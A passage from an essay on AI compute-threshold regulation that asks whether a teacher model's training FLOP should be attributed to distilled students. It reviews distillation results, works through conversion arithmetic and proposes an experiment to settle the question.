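| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and short summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and the API's summaries | 7% | 48% |

The teacher's training compute is the same in the first three rows, but the results range from 18% to 35%. For the smaller student, adding summaries raised the score by 17 points, and switching to the OpenAI model raised it by another 13. The smaller student with summaries also did better than a student eight times its size that saw only actions.

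The last row suggests that a stronger teacher can help a lot even when its owner hides its reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the same student went from 3% to 28% after learning from Luna. But the two teachers differ in much more than compute, and their summaries came from different sources, so the 13-point difference doesn't measure the effect of extra teacher compute. There is also no public figure for Luna's training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI could calculate that effect.

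OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a test of how much a teacher's hidden reasoning helps a student. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, giving some the teacher's exact reasoning and others high-level summaries. The students that saw the exact reasoning did better after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, according to the blogger O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, who gives no scores.

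If both sets of records came from the same teacher, its training compute can't explain the difference between the students. Generation compute wouldn't explain it either. A teacher has to write its reasoning before anyone can summarize it, so the summaries probably took slightly more compute to produce than the full records, but the student trained on the summaries did worse.

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and has an interest in showing that this works. But other behavior in the industry also suggests that it does. Google showed users Gemini's reasoning but quickly hid it, likely out of fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

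Training on a teacher's text can also produce large but narrow gains. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which training on good synthetic mathematics problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, from 45% to 68%. This took about 2% of the compute used in the model's original training. Until then, models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Small models still appear to be less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so a regulator that looked only at the mathematics score would overestimate what such a student had learned from its teacher.

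A teacher's text can also make a student worse, as it did for one of Lambert and Luccioni's student models. Niklaus and colleagues credit SmolLM2's success as a teacher to its fine-tuning, which added very little to its total training compute.

### Two thought experiments about perfect information

Erben and colleagues present two thought experiments in which no figures are missing. They argue that a regulator with complete records still couldn't tell how much a teacher's training had improved the student's data, and that even after measuring the student's gain, the regulator couldn't reliably convert it into FLOP. The Busbridge experiments illustrate the first point, since teachers trained with equal compute differed in quality.

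The figures for Tülu 405B show how large the second problem can be. The late training stage that Erben and colleagues analyzed took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP under their rules and raised the average score by 3 points, or about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP per point. All the earlier training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and produced a score of 58.2, an average of 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP per point. If an external model had added one point, the regulator could convert that point to compute at either rate, and the results would differ by a factor of about 4,000.

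When a student learns from several teachers, the gains measured for each teacher may not sum to the total gain. If two teachers give similar answers, removing either one changes little, so each seems to have contributed almost nothing, but removing both may make the student much worse.

The argument is strong for a model like Tülu, but the scaling laws show that the teacher's contribution can be converted into training compute under laboratory conditions. A researcher can measure the student's loss and estimate how much ordinary training a model of the same size would have needed to reach it. The teacher's contribution is the difference between that amount and the training the student actually received.

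Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens with soft labels from a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, and reaches a loss that would otherwise have taken 30 billion tokens. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Student's own training compute | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Ordinary training needed for the same loss | 1.8 × 10^20 |
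| Value of the teacher to this student | 6 × 10^19 |
| Compute used to produce the soft labels | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Teacher training compute | 7.2 × 10^21 |

Here the teaching is worth less than 1% of the teacher's training compute and about a fifth of the compute used to produce the labels. If the student trained for longer, the value could fall to zero. The conversion therefore applies to one student and one teacher, and a legislator couldn't use it as a general weight in an attribution rule. It also relies on a single measure of performance, but a student's gain in software engineering might be worth a great deal of ordinary training and its gain in factual knowledge almost none.

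### Whether an imperfect sign is better than none

A supporter of counting the teacher's compute can reply that Erben and colleagues demand more precision here than they do elsewhere. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for ability but the best one available. They also write that classification by threshold "does not need to be perfect", because the Commission can designate a model by its capabilities, and that thresholds work on a scale of orders of magnitude, where even an estimate that is several times too high may not matter much. By that standard, counting the teacher's compute doesn't require an exact conversion, only that it lead to fewer mistakes than counting nothing.

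This reply refutes the claim that attribution must be proportional to be useful, but it doesn't show that adding the teacher's FLOP would reduce mistakes. For small students, the sum is likely to be a poor guide. The 3.8-billion-parameter student's own training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and adding the teacher's training brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the student ten times as long would raise that total by less than 6%, although the student's own training clearly affects what it can do.

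A regulator could instead treat the teacher's compute as a separate sign of what the student can do. It might look more closely at a model that had both a very large teacher and substantial training of its own. New York's abandoned distillation clause was a crude version of this approach, which required a frontier teacher and a minimum cost for the student. The regulator wouldn't need a rate for converting the teacher's compute into student compute, but the teacher's compute would still have to add information that the student's own compute doesn't provide.

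Regulators could also find strong students without tracing their teachers. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend this as a check for false reports, but it could also flag a student that had learned a lot from a strong teacher. The check works only once the model exists, and it would also flag models whose developers had found a more efficient training method.

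### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could use open models to test whether the teacher's compute predicts what the student can do. They would fix the student's starting parameters, the prompts and the number of answer tokens, and change only the teacher. The teachers would need published training compute figures spanning at least two orders of magnitude. Some would also need to have similar training compute but differ in quality, so that the experiment could separate the effect of compute from that of better data or newer methods.

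The students would train only on the teacher's text, as an API customer's student would. The researchers would repeat the runs with different student sizes and amounts of text, and with the teacher's full reasoning as well as summaries of it. They would also train students on text written by people, to see what each learns without a teacher model. The tests should cover many subjects, because a student can improve greatly in one and stay the same in the others.

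Researchers could then predict the scores of students they had kept out of the analysis. One method would use only the students' own training compute and size, another would add generation compute, and another would add the teacher's training compute. Average error is a useful measure, but a regulator would care more about how many capable students each method placed below a threshold and how many weak ones it placed above it.

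A basic version would be affordable. Five teachers, four student sizes and three amounts of text make 60 runs. If every run trained a 70-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens, training would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text would add at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP if no teacher had more than 405 billion active parameters. The total is about 3% of the EU threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly half a million dollars, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 20% in generation. Comparing full reasoning with summaries would about double the total. Erben and colleagues have asked whether enforcement authorities could fund related, targeted experiments to measure how quickly training methods become more efficient.

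If the teacher's compute improved the predictions even after the researchers controlled for the student's size and its own training, Erben and colleagues' case for leaving out the teacher's compute would be much weaker. If the improvement disappeared when they compared teachers of equal quality, regulators would do better to consider how capable the teacher is. Fine-tuning runs of this size couldn't settle what happens when a teacher generates trillions of tokens for a student's main training, which is also the case where generation compute alone can bring a student close to the threshold. Testing that case would take a much larger experiment.
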